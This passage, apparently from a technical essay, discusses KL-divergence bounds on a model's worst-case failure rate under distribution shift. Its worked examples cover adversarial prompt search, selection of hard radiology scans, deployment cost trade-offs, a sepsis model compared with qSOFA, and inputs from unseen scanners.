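Some deployments contain adversaries, and the KL bound can then be exact. Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of prompts, and 1% of deployment prompts come from users who keep searching until they find one that makes it fail. If they find each failing prompt in proportion to its original probability, the overall failure rate rises to 1.01% and the divergence is 0.037 nats. No distribution within 0.037 nats has a higher failure rate, because these users raise the probability of every failing prompt by the same factor, as the worst-case distribution does.

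People can also select hard inputs without hostile intent. Radiologists might read the clear scans themselves and give the model only the most difficult 10%. If the model failed on 1% of all scans and every failure is among the difficult ones, its failure rate rises to 10%. The KL divergence of this shift is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, which gives a KL bound of 64%. Limiting the likelihood ratio to 10 instead gives a bound of exactly 10%. As with the best of 16 samples, selection can make failures much more common, but the way the inputs are selected may justify a tighter bound than KL does.

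Severe harm is another reason for caution, because even a small chance of the worst case may be unacceptable. Suppose each use of a system brings a benefit of 1 and each failure does harm of 1,000, so the system is worth using if it fails less than 0.1% of the time. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03% without a shift and 1.65% with a shift of up to 0.05 nats. If the developer treats these as the only two possible failure rates, deployment is worthwhile only when the chance of the higher one is below 4.3%. If each failure did harm of 100 instead, a chance of up to 60% of the higher rate would be acceptable.

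A rule that considers only the worst case would reject the system at either cost. Rejecting it can also do harm if people then continue with something worse. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared their sepsis model with qSOFA, a simple warning score already in use, on the groups of patients for whom the model did worst. The model was still significantly more accurate at every group size. A regulator who looked only at the model's worst case would have missed this. However, accuracy is a weak measure here because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a system that never diagnosed it would be 97.9% accurate. A better comparison would count missed cases and false alarms separately.

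A very loose bound can also mislead the people who rely on it. At a radius of 1 nat, a model with a 10% failure rate has a worst-case failure rate of 69%, and anyone who reads this as a forecast will overestimate the risk. People who have seen many such bounds far exceed the actual failure rates may start to ignore them, even in a deployment where users do search for failures.

The case for the full KL ball is therefore strongest when someone may deliberately seek out failures, or when the developer does not reliably know what will change. For changes such as a different mix of clinics, a narrower set with a justified limit is more useful. The developer can report both bounds, with the assumptions behind each.

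### Too high for familiar inputs and too low for new ones

A conservative bound can still underestimate the risk when the deployment distribution lies outside the uncertainty set. Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of training cases, and a radius of 0.1 nats gives a worst-case failure rate of 2.3%. In deployment, 95% of cases are familiar, and the model fails on 0.02% of them. The other 5% come from a new scanner whose images had zero probability under the training distribution, and the model fails on 60% of those. The overall failure rate is 3.0%, which exceeds the bound even though the bound is more than 100 times the failure rate on familiar cases.

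Narrower sets that reweight the existing data have the same limitation. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will perform in an intensive care unit, where some events never seen in an emergency department occur. No radius, however large, would have covered the new scanner. If a separate allowance had been made for up to 5% of cases being unfamiliar, the limit would have been 0.95 × 2.3% + 5%, or about 7.2%, and the guarantee would have held.
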